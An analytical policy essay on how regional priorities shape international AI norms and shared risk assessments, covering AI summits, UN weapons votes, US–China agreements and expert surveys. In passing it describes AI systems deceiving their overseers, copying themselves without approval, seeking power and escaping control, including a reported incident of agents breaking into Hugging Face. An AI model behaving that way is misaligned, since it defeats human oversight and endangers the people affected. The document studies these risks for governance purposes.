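Position in the AI economy is the best-supported explanation for differences in priorities. It explains why African ministers talk about ownership and Indian officials talk about service jobs, and it applies to differences within countries as well as between them. National mood may be part of why Asian-educated researchers are hopeful, but experts' views differ too much from the public's for a national poll to substitute for a survey of experts.

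Familiarity with AI is weakly linked to individuals' beliefs about it, and nobody has shown that familiarity differs between regions in a way that would explain their disagreements. Limits on speech affect what foreigners hear from China, but there is little sign that they create the optimism there. Memories of economic growth are a plausible explanation for the regional differences, but this is still a guess.

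None of the five easily explains why researchers educated in Asia gave extinction a higher median probability. Slightly different answers could have produced that gap, so it may not need a deep explanation. Their early dates for high-level machine intelligence, however, appeared in three separate surveys and are the best-established difference between regions. The opinion polls contain almost nothing that could explain this difference, because they measure how people feel about AI, not when they expect it.

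## What the differences do to international norms on AI

Signatures and votes are weak evidence of what a country believes. Governments that expect very different things from AI have signed the same declarations about it, and governments that have all promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control voted against a United Nations resolution demanding it.

An alignment norm is an international understanding about whose values AI should follow and how people keep it under control. Expectations about AI can affect such a norm when someone chooses its subject, when diplomats settle its wording, and when governments decide whether to sign and, later, whether to comply.

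### Four summits and their declarations

Since 2023 governments have held four large AI summits, each of which produced a declaration that is not legally binding. The host largely chose the subject. Britain invited countries to Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of frontier AI. France widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, and India chose "impact" as its theme. The table shows who signed each declaration, and its Seoul row covers the ministers' statement.

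| Summit | Main subject | Wording on catastrophe | China | India | African states | US | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier safety | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes | Yes | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusion | "Severe risks" | No | Yes | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None | Yes | Yes | Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and others | No | No |
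| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and benefits | None | Yes | Yes | Several | Yes | Yes |

Ministers in Seoul described the danger more specifically than the Bletchley signatories had, giving examples such as models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. A smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the European Union, signed a separate declaration there, and none came from China, India or Africa.

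Over time, the summit declarations dropped their warnings and more signatories joined. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed at Bletchley, and nearly 90 countries and international organisations signed in New Delhi. Four summits are too few to show that the milder wording attracted more signatories, and the later hosts also invited more countries.

Even the countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration may not have agreed about the risk of catastrophe from AI. The declaration also covers bias, privacy and help for developing countries, so a British minister could sign it because of the paragraph on frontier models, and a Rwandan minister because of the one on building up poorer countries' abilities. Like that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, it gives no probability for the harm it warns about.

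A missing signature can be just as ambiguous. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris declaration. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain therefore wanted the declaration to say more about danger, while the Americans seem to have wanted less governance, but the list of signatories doesn't show this difference.

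A year later the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, even though Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was compatible with that position because its main initiatives were voluntary.

Almost nothing in these declarations is specific enough for a government to break. Companies made promises in Seoul that were easier to check. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, agreed to publish by the Paris summit how they would handle severe risks, and several missed the deadline.

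### China's plan and the UN dialogue

China aims its proposals at countries that fear being left out. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which held that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. In July 2025 China followed it with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which combines risk assessment and safety testing with computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source models and training for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

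The United States had published its own action plan three days earlier. Both governments offer AI to other countries, but the United States wants to sell complete packages to its allies, while China presents its offer as cooperation open to everyone. The Chinese approach also serves China's interests, because a norm against obstructing other countries' AI development would count against American controls on chip exports. An African minister who knows this may still prefer an offer that includes computing power to a declaration that doesn't.

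The American and Chinese governments have agreed easily on general language at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and in July it adopted a Chinese one, also without a vote, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. Each country supported the other's resolution. Neither resolution required the United States to sell China more chips or China to let foreigners inspect its models.

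In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, including countries such as Burundi that were not at the 2023 Bletchley summit. The agenda is broad enough for all four communities, covering safety, human rights, open-source software and gaps in countries' abilities. But the dialogue's chairs can only summarise what governments say, and its mandate excludes military AI.

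The United States still objected to the dialogue. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The dialogue has no such control, so he was presumably worried that it might gain it later.

### Military AI as a test

Keeping a person involved in a military decision takes time, and a slower army may lose. Votes on military AI are therefore a better test of what governments think about human control than summit declarations, because governments give up almost nothing by signing a declaration.

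The table shows four UN votes. The 2023 figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and the December 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). "For or absent" means that a country was not listed as opposing or abstaining.

| Resolution | For–against–abstained | China | India | US | African opponents |
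|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Abstained | Against | For | Mali, Niger |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | For or absent | Against | Burundi |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167–5–5 | For or absent | For or absent | Against | Burundi |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Not against | Not against | Against | Burundi, Central African Republic |

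No African state abstained on the first three resolutions, so most African governments probably voted for them. They have been less prominent in drafting. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) lists 31 sponsors of the 2025 text, of which only Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone are African.

India opposed the 2023 resolution partly on procedural grounds. Its diplomats argued that talks on autonomous weapons belonged in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that a second process would compete with them. The 2025 resolution explicitly supported the Geneva talks, which may be why India did not oppose it.

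The United States moved in the other direction, from supporting the resolution in 2023 to opposing it two years later. The change of president explains this better than any change in the weapons. The 2025 text was not demanding either, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that it did not call for immediate negotiations on a treaty.

China's abstentions are consistent with its long-standing position. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover hardly anything. Among other conditions, a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once it had started. An army could therefore exempt a drone from the ban by fitting it with an off switch, even if nobody was likely to use the switch in time.

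The nuclear vote shows that governments can share a stated belief and still reject a text about it. Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, which demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. All three had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should make those decisions. Their opposition doesn't imply that they want AI to make them, since the resolution also covered command and communications systems, and nuclear powers tend to resist instructions from countries without nuclear weapons.

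### The Geneva talks and the REAIM summits

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has grown, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one country can block it. In September 2025, 42 states said the Dutch chair's draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later over 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

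In November, the main conference at the UN talks on AI "killer robots" agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting to negotiate rules, but the proposal failed. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it less favourably.

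A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support from the largest powers. About 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, at a summit that Kenya co-hosted, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. India attended both summits without endorsing either text. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States did. The texts had become more concrete by then, but relations between Washington and its allies had also worsened, so the wording may not have been the only reason fewer countries signed.

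### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026 China and the United States set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but both are about AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese State Council did not use it.

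Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone strike on one truck might fall under the first description but not the second.

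"Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has ten minutes to approve a computer's list of 200 targets is involved but hardly in control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

The Geneva conference ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting, without the binding rules that many countries wanted. The American position in both places makes sense if Trump's officials believe in human control but don't want anyone else to define or enforce it, or if they saw the Shenzhen agreement as a gesture that required little of them. To know which explanation is right, an observer would need to see whether the Pentagon would give up a weapon that works faster without human control.

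At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has been no more willing than the United States to vote for limits on autonomous weapons, although Xi's position sounds more cautious.

### The scientists' red lines

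Scientists have agreed on much more specific limits than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers, mainly from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024 participants proposed five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
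- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan from Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on red lines that inspectors could verify.

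The red lines are good evidence that some leading Chinese and Western scientists fear the same events. The scientists signed a statement about particular behaviours, which leaves less room for private interpretations than the word "safety" does. But people who already took the danger seriously were the most likely to accept the invitation. Yao, Zhang, Xue, Bengio, Hinton and Russell had all co-written the paper on managing extreme AI risks, so the red lines are not independent evidence of what their colleagues think.

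The agreement also doesn't extend to the companies. The "fully self-training" model that Zhipu hopes to build would cross the first line unless people approved and assisted each improvement. American companies have similar plans. "Approval" might mean that a committee studies every new model, or only that one engineer started the whole process.

Indian and African researchers were largely absent. Most would probably accept the five lines, but some would want to add others. If the group had included Ireri and colleagues at ILINA, for example, it might have asked how much damage counts as serious in a small economy.

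### Who expects rules, and who wants them

Foreign policy experts expect little from these efforts. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented. Sixty-eight per cent expected the productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors, an outcome much like the one African ministers fear.

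The experts thought an agreement between China and the United States was the most likely route to binding rules. But they were answering a conditional question in the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, about who will have driven a binding framework if one emerges. Someone who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of any binding agreement could still answer "the United States and China".

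Two other results also look different in light of the questionnaire. Brandt and Segal write that more than 70 per cent called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents had rated how much various events would shift their forecasts if they happened within three years, so the figure doesn't show how many expect an accident. Brandt and Segal also report that 64 per cent think developing countries can benefit meaningfully only if developers fundamentally change how they build AI. None of the four answer options mentioned such a change. The closest was that AI becomes cheap enough for poorer countries to skip stages of development, which sounds much more hopeful.

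CFR asked respondents where they were based, but the takeaways give no results by region. A breakdown would be useful because experts in Nairobi may view a deal between two superpowers differently from experts in Washington.

Ordinary people's preferences don't always match their governments' diplomacy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because of this randomization, if people choose international proposals more often than national ones, the word "international" made the difference.

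| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
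| Britain | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |

China's government promotes global governance, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The Trump administration rejects global governance, but Americans had no clear preference, so the administration can't claim much public support for its position. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers see less need for international rules because their countries are already strong. A country's position in AI is also the best explanation for its experts' priorities.

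These preferences are weak. Across all seven countries, the gap between international and national rules was about 3 percentage points, a quarter of the gap between safety and innovation. The samples also came from online panels, which may not represent India or South Africa as a whole. Still, support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where the governments with the most advanced weapons have been least willing to accept them.

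### A narrow norm or a broad one

A narrow norm would cover only dangers that every government wants to avoid, such as AI that launches nuclear weapons or copies itself where no one can control it. Its supporters can point out that few countries build frontier models, so an agreement between China and the United States would cover most of the immediate danger. Negotiators could also finish sooner if they left out trade, language and development. Speed matters most to people who, like Amodei, expect a catastrophe soon.

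A narrow norm also requires less agreement about the future. A Chinese official who expects superintelligence in 2049 and an American who expects it in 2028 can both support a ban on unsupervised self-replication, even if one fears extinction and the other foreign sabotage. But when the ban becomes burdensome, the official who thinks the danger is 20 years away will be readier to make exceptions.

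A broad norm would add access to computing power, a share of the profits, and protection from everyday harms. The strongest argument for it is that rules on frontier AI will eventually depend on compliance by countries that don't build it, because they host data centres, run downloaded models and see the first signs of many accidents. A government has little reason to pay for inspectors if the agreement does nothing about the problems its country expects to have. Poorer countries may also be unable to comply without help, even if they agree with the aim.

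A norm that covers every subject can easily contain no real commitments. The New Delhi declaration accommodates nearly everyone's hopes, but no government had to change its plans to sign it. Adding subjects also gives each country more opportunities to delay agreement on the others. Agreement on nuclear launches, for example, should not have to wait for a decision on who pays for data centres in Malawi.

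Critics of both approaches object that powerful countries will set the terms either way. With a narrow norm, Washington and Beijing would decide which dangers count as shared. They might also use the norm to protect their lead, for instance by declaring open-weight models too dangerous to release, which would hurt Indian and African developers who rely on them. A broad norm would give the same two countries influence over how other governments vote, because they own most of what the others want. A government that depends on Chinese models or American chips may vote with its supplier regardless of its own views on AI.

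The objection is right about the imbalance of power, but the imbalance would be at least as great without a norm, because the companies and governments that build frontier AI would then make the decisions alone. It is a better reason to change how countries negotiate than to give up on norms. Countries could agree on a few narrow bans first, let all governments help define the thresholds, and offer testing equipment and training to those that join. Kenya would still have less power than China, but its officials could argue for a definition of catastrophe that includes catastrophes in Kenya.

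A good first step would be to open the incident channel between China and the United States to other governments. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and shut down hospitals in Nairobi, the September agreement would give the United States a way to warn China, but not Kenya. Expanding the channel would cost very little, and governments would not first have to agree on when superintelligence will arrive.

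## Whether one risk assessment can serve all four communities

A shared assessment could give all four communities the same evidence about AI's dangers, but probably not a single ranking of those dangers. People who agree about how likely each harm is may still disagree about which matters most, and the average of their answers can depend mainly on whom the organisers invited.

Assessing risk takes five steps: listing the risks, estimating how likely each is, grading how bad it would be, combining different people's judgements, and deciding how much risk calls for action. Regional differences can affect every step. The Delphi study published in June 2026 is a useful test case because its team took all five steps with a panel mostly from two continents.

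### The study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons others had given anonymously.

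For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The table shows the four risks with the highest average severity.

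| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI skills, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause harm through human misuse or through the AI acting by itself. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that developers racing each other will release unsafe systems.

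These percentages can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because one disaster could belong to several categories. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. The team did not estimate the combined chance, but if its averages are right, that chance is at least 21.5 per cent, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

Of the 211 participants whose region is known, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe, 17 people were in Asia and two were in Africa. "Asia" again includes both China and India. Neither the paper nor the charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* divide the results by region. The team put its data online, but the data could not support a useful regional comparison, because only 34 to 163 experts rated each risk. The team required ten ratings before it considered a result stable. If people in Asia made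 up the same 8 per cent of the raters for every risk, only five of the 24 risks would have had ten or more raters in Asia, and environmental harm would have had about three.

The team's definition of consensus could also hide disagreement between regions. On questions about who is vulnerable to a risk and who should deal with it, the team declared a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were exactly on it. Asian and African participants together made up only 9 per cent of those with a known region, so the team could have reported a consensus even if all of them had disagreed with the rest, provided the other answers were close enough together.

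Showing people the group's answers may also hide regional differences. A participant in Nairobi who rates a risk 2 and then sees that nearly everyone else chose 4 may move to 3 because the others' reasons are good, or because she assumes she misunderstood the question. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but most of the reasons she reads still come from North America and Europe.

### Lists, likelihoods and severity

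The team took its list from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The list covers most of the four communities' worries, from biased software and lost jobs to AI that pursues its own goals. But it has no separate entry for a foreign supplier cutting off its service, which Chinese officials count as an AI risk, or for a country never getting useful AI. The closest entry, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", combines the African worry about missing out with the fear that a small group will use AI to seize power, so its 18 per cent doesn't show which of the two the experts had in mind.

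Experts who estimate likelihoods under "business as usual" may be assuming different policies, because the phrase means that governments continue their existing practices, and those differ between countries. An expert in Beijing may picture a country where companies must register chatbots before release, while one in San Francisco pictures a country with no such rule. The five-year limit also matters because researchers educated in Asia have tended to expect human-level machines sooner. This gives them a reason to put more of the danger before 2030, even if they consider the technology no more dangerous than others do.

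The severity scale raises harder problems because it measures financial losses in dollars rather than as a share of a country's economy. A $50 billion loss would be more than a third of Kenya's annual output, but it has no grade on the team's scale, where "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion. Ireri and colleagues would count a $6.5 billion loss as a catastrophe for Kenya, but the scale grades it "severe". The $41 million they would use for São Tomé and Príncipe is two grades below "catastrophic".

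The scale's monetary amounts are easy to adjust for a country's size, but it also covers democracy and privacy, and counts "authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state" as catastrophes. Many Western experts would agree, but China's government would probably not accept a scale that could class its policies as a disaster comparable to a million deaths. The team acknowledges that harms with the same grade may not be equally severe, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths.

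Politics can affect the evidence as well as the scale. One participant argued that AI already causes severe discrimination, citing the treatment of Uyghurs and Palestinians. An anonymous panel can publish that comment, but one that needed every government's approval would probably have to leave it out.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose one group of experts gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 5 per cent. These were the medians for Asian-educated and Western-educated researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, used here only as an illustration. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, which statisticians call a linear pool:

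p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two estimates, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, which add up to 1. If the first group has 8 per cent of the weight, about the Asian share of the Delphi panel, the result is

0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 5% = 5.4%

With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 7.5 per cent. The Delphi study's averages are also linear pools. Each person who rated a risk counted equally, so a region's influence depended on how many of its experts rated that risk.

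Another method, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p). A 10 per cent chance becomes odds of 1 to 9, and a 5 per cent chance becomes 1 to 19. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product, which then has to be turned back into a probability:

o = √(o₁ × o₂) = √(1/9 × 1/19) ≈ 0.0765

p = o/(1 + o) ≈ 7.1%

In this example, the choice of weights affects the average far more than the choice of formula. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the average by about two percentage points, while changing the formula lowers it by less than half a point.

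The choice of formula matters more when experts' estimates are further apart. If one expert says 0.1 per cent and another says 50 per cent, the linear pool gives 25 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 3 per cent. The linear pool stays high if anyone is very worried. The geometric mean gives more influence to a confident sceptic, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. Western experts disagree enough about extinction for this choice to matter even on a panel with nobody from China, India or Africa.

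Neither formula determines what the weights should be, so the organisers have to choose them, and that choice is partly about who deserves a say. Counting every expert equally favours places where many people have jobs in AI risk. Counting every region equally gives an African expert on a small panel much more influence than an American expert. Weighting by population would give China and India more than a third of the total weight.

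### Agreeing on the odds but not on the priority

Now suppose that two groups differ only in how bad they think each of two harms would be. Both give a 5 per cent chance to an AI system escaping control and shutting down power grids across a continent, and a 40 per cent chance to AI destroying much of a country's service work. Multiplying chance by severity gives each group's score for each harm. All the numbers are invented.

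| Harm | Chance | Severity, first group | Score, first group | Severity, second group | Score, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid shutdown | 5% | 100 | 5 | 60 | 3 |
| Lost service jobs | 40% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 |

The first group would deal with the grids first and the second with jobs, perhaps because the state in the second group's country doesn't help people who lose their jobs. The average scores are 4 for the grids and 6 for jobs. A minister who saw only the averages would conclude that the experts put jobs first, although half of them put the grids first.

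Paying for more research on how likely each harm is would not help the minister settle this disagreement, because the groups already agree about likelihood. They need to discuss what makes a harm serious, and people outside the panel have as much right to an opinion on that as AI experts do.

The average ranking can also change with who takes part, even if nobody changes their mind and no new evidence appears. Jobs come first when the groups have equal weight, but the grids come first once the first group has more than five-sixths of the weight. If that group has 92 per cent, for example, the grids score about 4.8 and jobs about 4.3.

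Averaging also works only if both groups use the scale in the same way. If the second group gave severities of 6 and 2 instead of 60 and 20, it would still consider a grid shutdown three times as bad and still rank jobs first. But its scores would be so small that the average would put the grids first, by 2.65 to 2.4. A community whose experts avoid high numbers would lose influence without knowing it.

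### Deciding when to act

According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for governing risk would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper cites two documents on this point, both about the safety of dams in the United States. Few people anywhere would accept a dam with a one in ten chance of killing a million people. But the same threshold may be less acceptable for a harm that counts as catastrophic only because it costs $100 billion, especially to a country that expects AI to save many lives in its clinics.

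It is also uncertain whether some risks exceed the 10 per cent line. The experts gave false information a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is 8.9 to 18.1 per cent. The team uses 10 per cent only to compare risks, and warns that slightly different definitions of severity could move some risks across the line.

Even if countries agreed on a risk threshold, they would need to respond to it differently. Governments with no frontier AI company to stop, such as Kenya's, would have to prepare their hospitals and banks for trouble or press others to act. A shared assessment that recommends only a halt to training would be of little use to them.

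### Three international attempts

Three international projects have tried to produce a shared account of AI's risks or of the research those risks require. The projects differ in how they choose members and handle disagreement.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | The secretary-general proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | Singapore organises a conference with a steering committee |
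| Representation | Advisers from 29 countries, including China, India and Kenya | 40 members, including an Indian and people from at least eight African countries | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with strong Chinese participation |
| Who settles the text | The independent writers | The members | The organisers, after several rounds of comments |

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Its advisory panel had places for 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU (UK Government, *International AI Safety Report*). For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 countries nominated someone to the panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The report's secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute (IISD, *Expert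 Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

The advisers could comment on the science, but the writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a finding that embarrassed it. For the same reason, nominating an adviser doesn't mean that China or India accepts everything in the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy.

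The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger claim to represent the world. António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places. The panel's list and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Africans therefore make up at least a fifth of the panel, compared with less than 1 per cent of the Delphi participants whose region is known. The South African member is Vukosi Marivate, who co-wrote the Masakhane paper on African languages. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired India's guidelines committee, is also a member.

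The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two of the panel's 40 members nevertheless come from the United States, and all serve in a personal capacity. China's delegate asked the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a "core issue". Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion, and to publish the rules.

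The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and coverage of it differed in emphasis. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, led with the risk of catastrophe. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, from the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, led with unequal benefits. The panel's two chairs also stressed different concerns. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, while the journalist Maria Ressa warns that humanity will "fail to realize the gains it promises" if it continues on its present course.

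A report that includes every community's concerns is easier for 40 people to sign but less helpful to a finance minister who has to choose between testing AI systems and retraining workers.

An agreed definition of AI can also obscure who is responsible for it. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition moves the people who design and develop AI further out of view than earlier OECD and EU definitions did, and that this supposedly neutral choice is political. His criticism applies less well to the whole report, where, as he acknowledges, the panel names decisions about design and deployment as the main causes of one kind of harm. But governments often copy definitions into laws, so a vague one could make it harder to hold a company responsible.

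The panel dealt with uncertainty more carefully in its September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition is narrower than Li Qiang's, which also covers some kinds of misuse. The panel separates what happened in the summer from what more capable agents might do later. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. People who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who think it will never arrive could both accept this account of the incident.

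Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries at the UN, describes this difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The International AI Safety Report gives its writers more independence, while the UN panel has a wider mandate from governments. It isn't yet clear which of them governments will listen to when acting on a finding would be expensive.

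The Singapore Consensus avoids much of the difficulty by covering less. It lists research priorities but does not assess how likely each danger is. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first edition in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. For Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the organisers sent a draft to the steering committee and all the participants, revised it several times, kept the points of "broad consensus" and left out policy.

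Five of the 14 steering committee members, including Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, work for Chinese organisations. None works for an Indian or African one. The wider list of contributors includes staff from Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, an official from India's IT ministry, and Stephanie Kasaon, who also worked on the ILINA paper about African safety tests. Contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers or governments. The document is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists want much of the same research, but it gives little evidence of which harms they would put first.

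The three projects also share people and source material. Bengio chairs the first, co-chairs the second and sits on the steering committee of the third. Ravindran has advised the first and belongs to the second, and the Singapore organisers drew many of their research proposals from the International AI Safety Report. Agreement among the three projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

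### Possible remedies

A quota for each region, the most obvious remedy, would not guarantee that each region's views are represented. The UN panel shows that organisers can find qualified Africans when they have to, but researchers from Nairobi, Bangalore and Beijing who trained at the same universities and attend the same conferences may agree with one another more than with officials at home. Governments may also try to fill the places with loyal candidates. Ukraine abstained on the UN appointments because it objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

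Reweighting corrects the balance between groups after people have answered. The Delphi team suggests a similar method, "re-weighted sampling", for future studies. Reweighting works only if each group is large enough. If Africa had a quarter of the weight in the Delphi study, the result would look more representative, but each of the two African participants would count for as much as about 35 of the others. If one of them changed an estimate from 5 to 45 per cent, the world average would rise by five percentage points.

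Organisers could instead publish each region's results separately. In the grids and jobs example, this would show that the groups agree about likelihood but disagree about severity. With small groups, though, chance differences would look like regional ones. Separate results could also expose participants, since many of the Delphi experts put their names to the paper and anyone who knows the field could guess who the two Africans were. A government that disliked the overall result could also quote whichever region gave the lowest number. Publishing the spread of answers within each region would make that harder, because readers would see how much the regions overlap.

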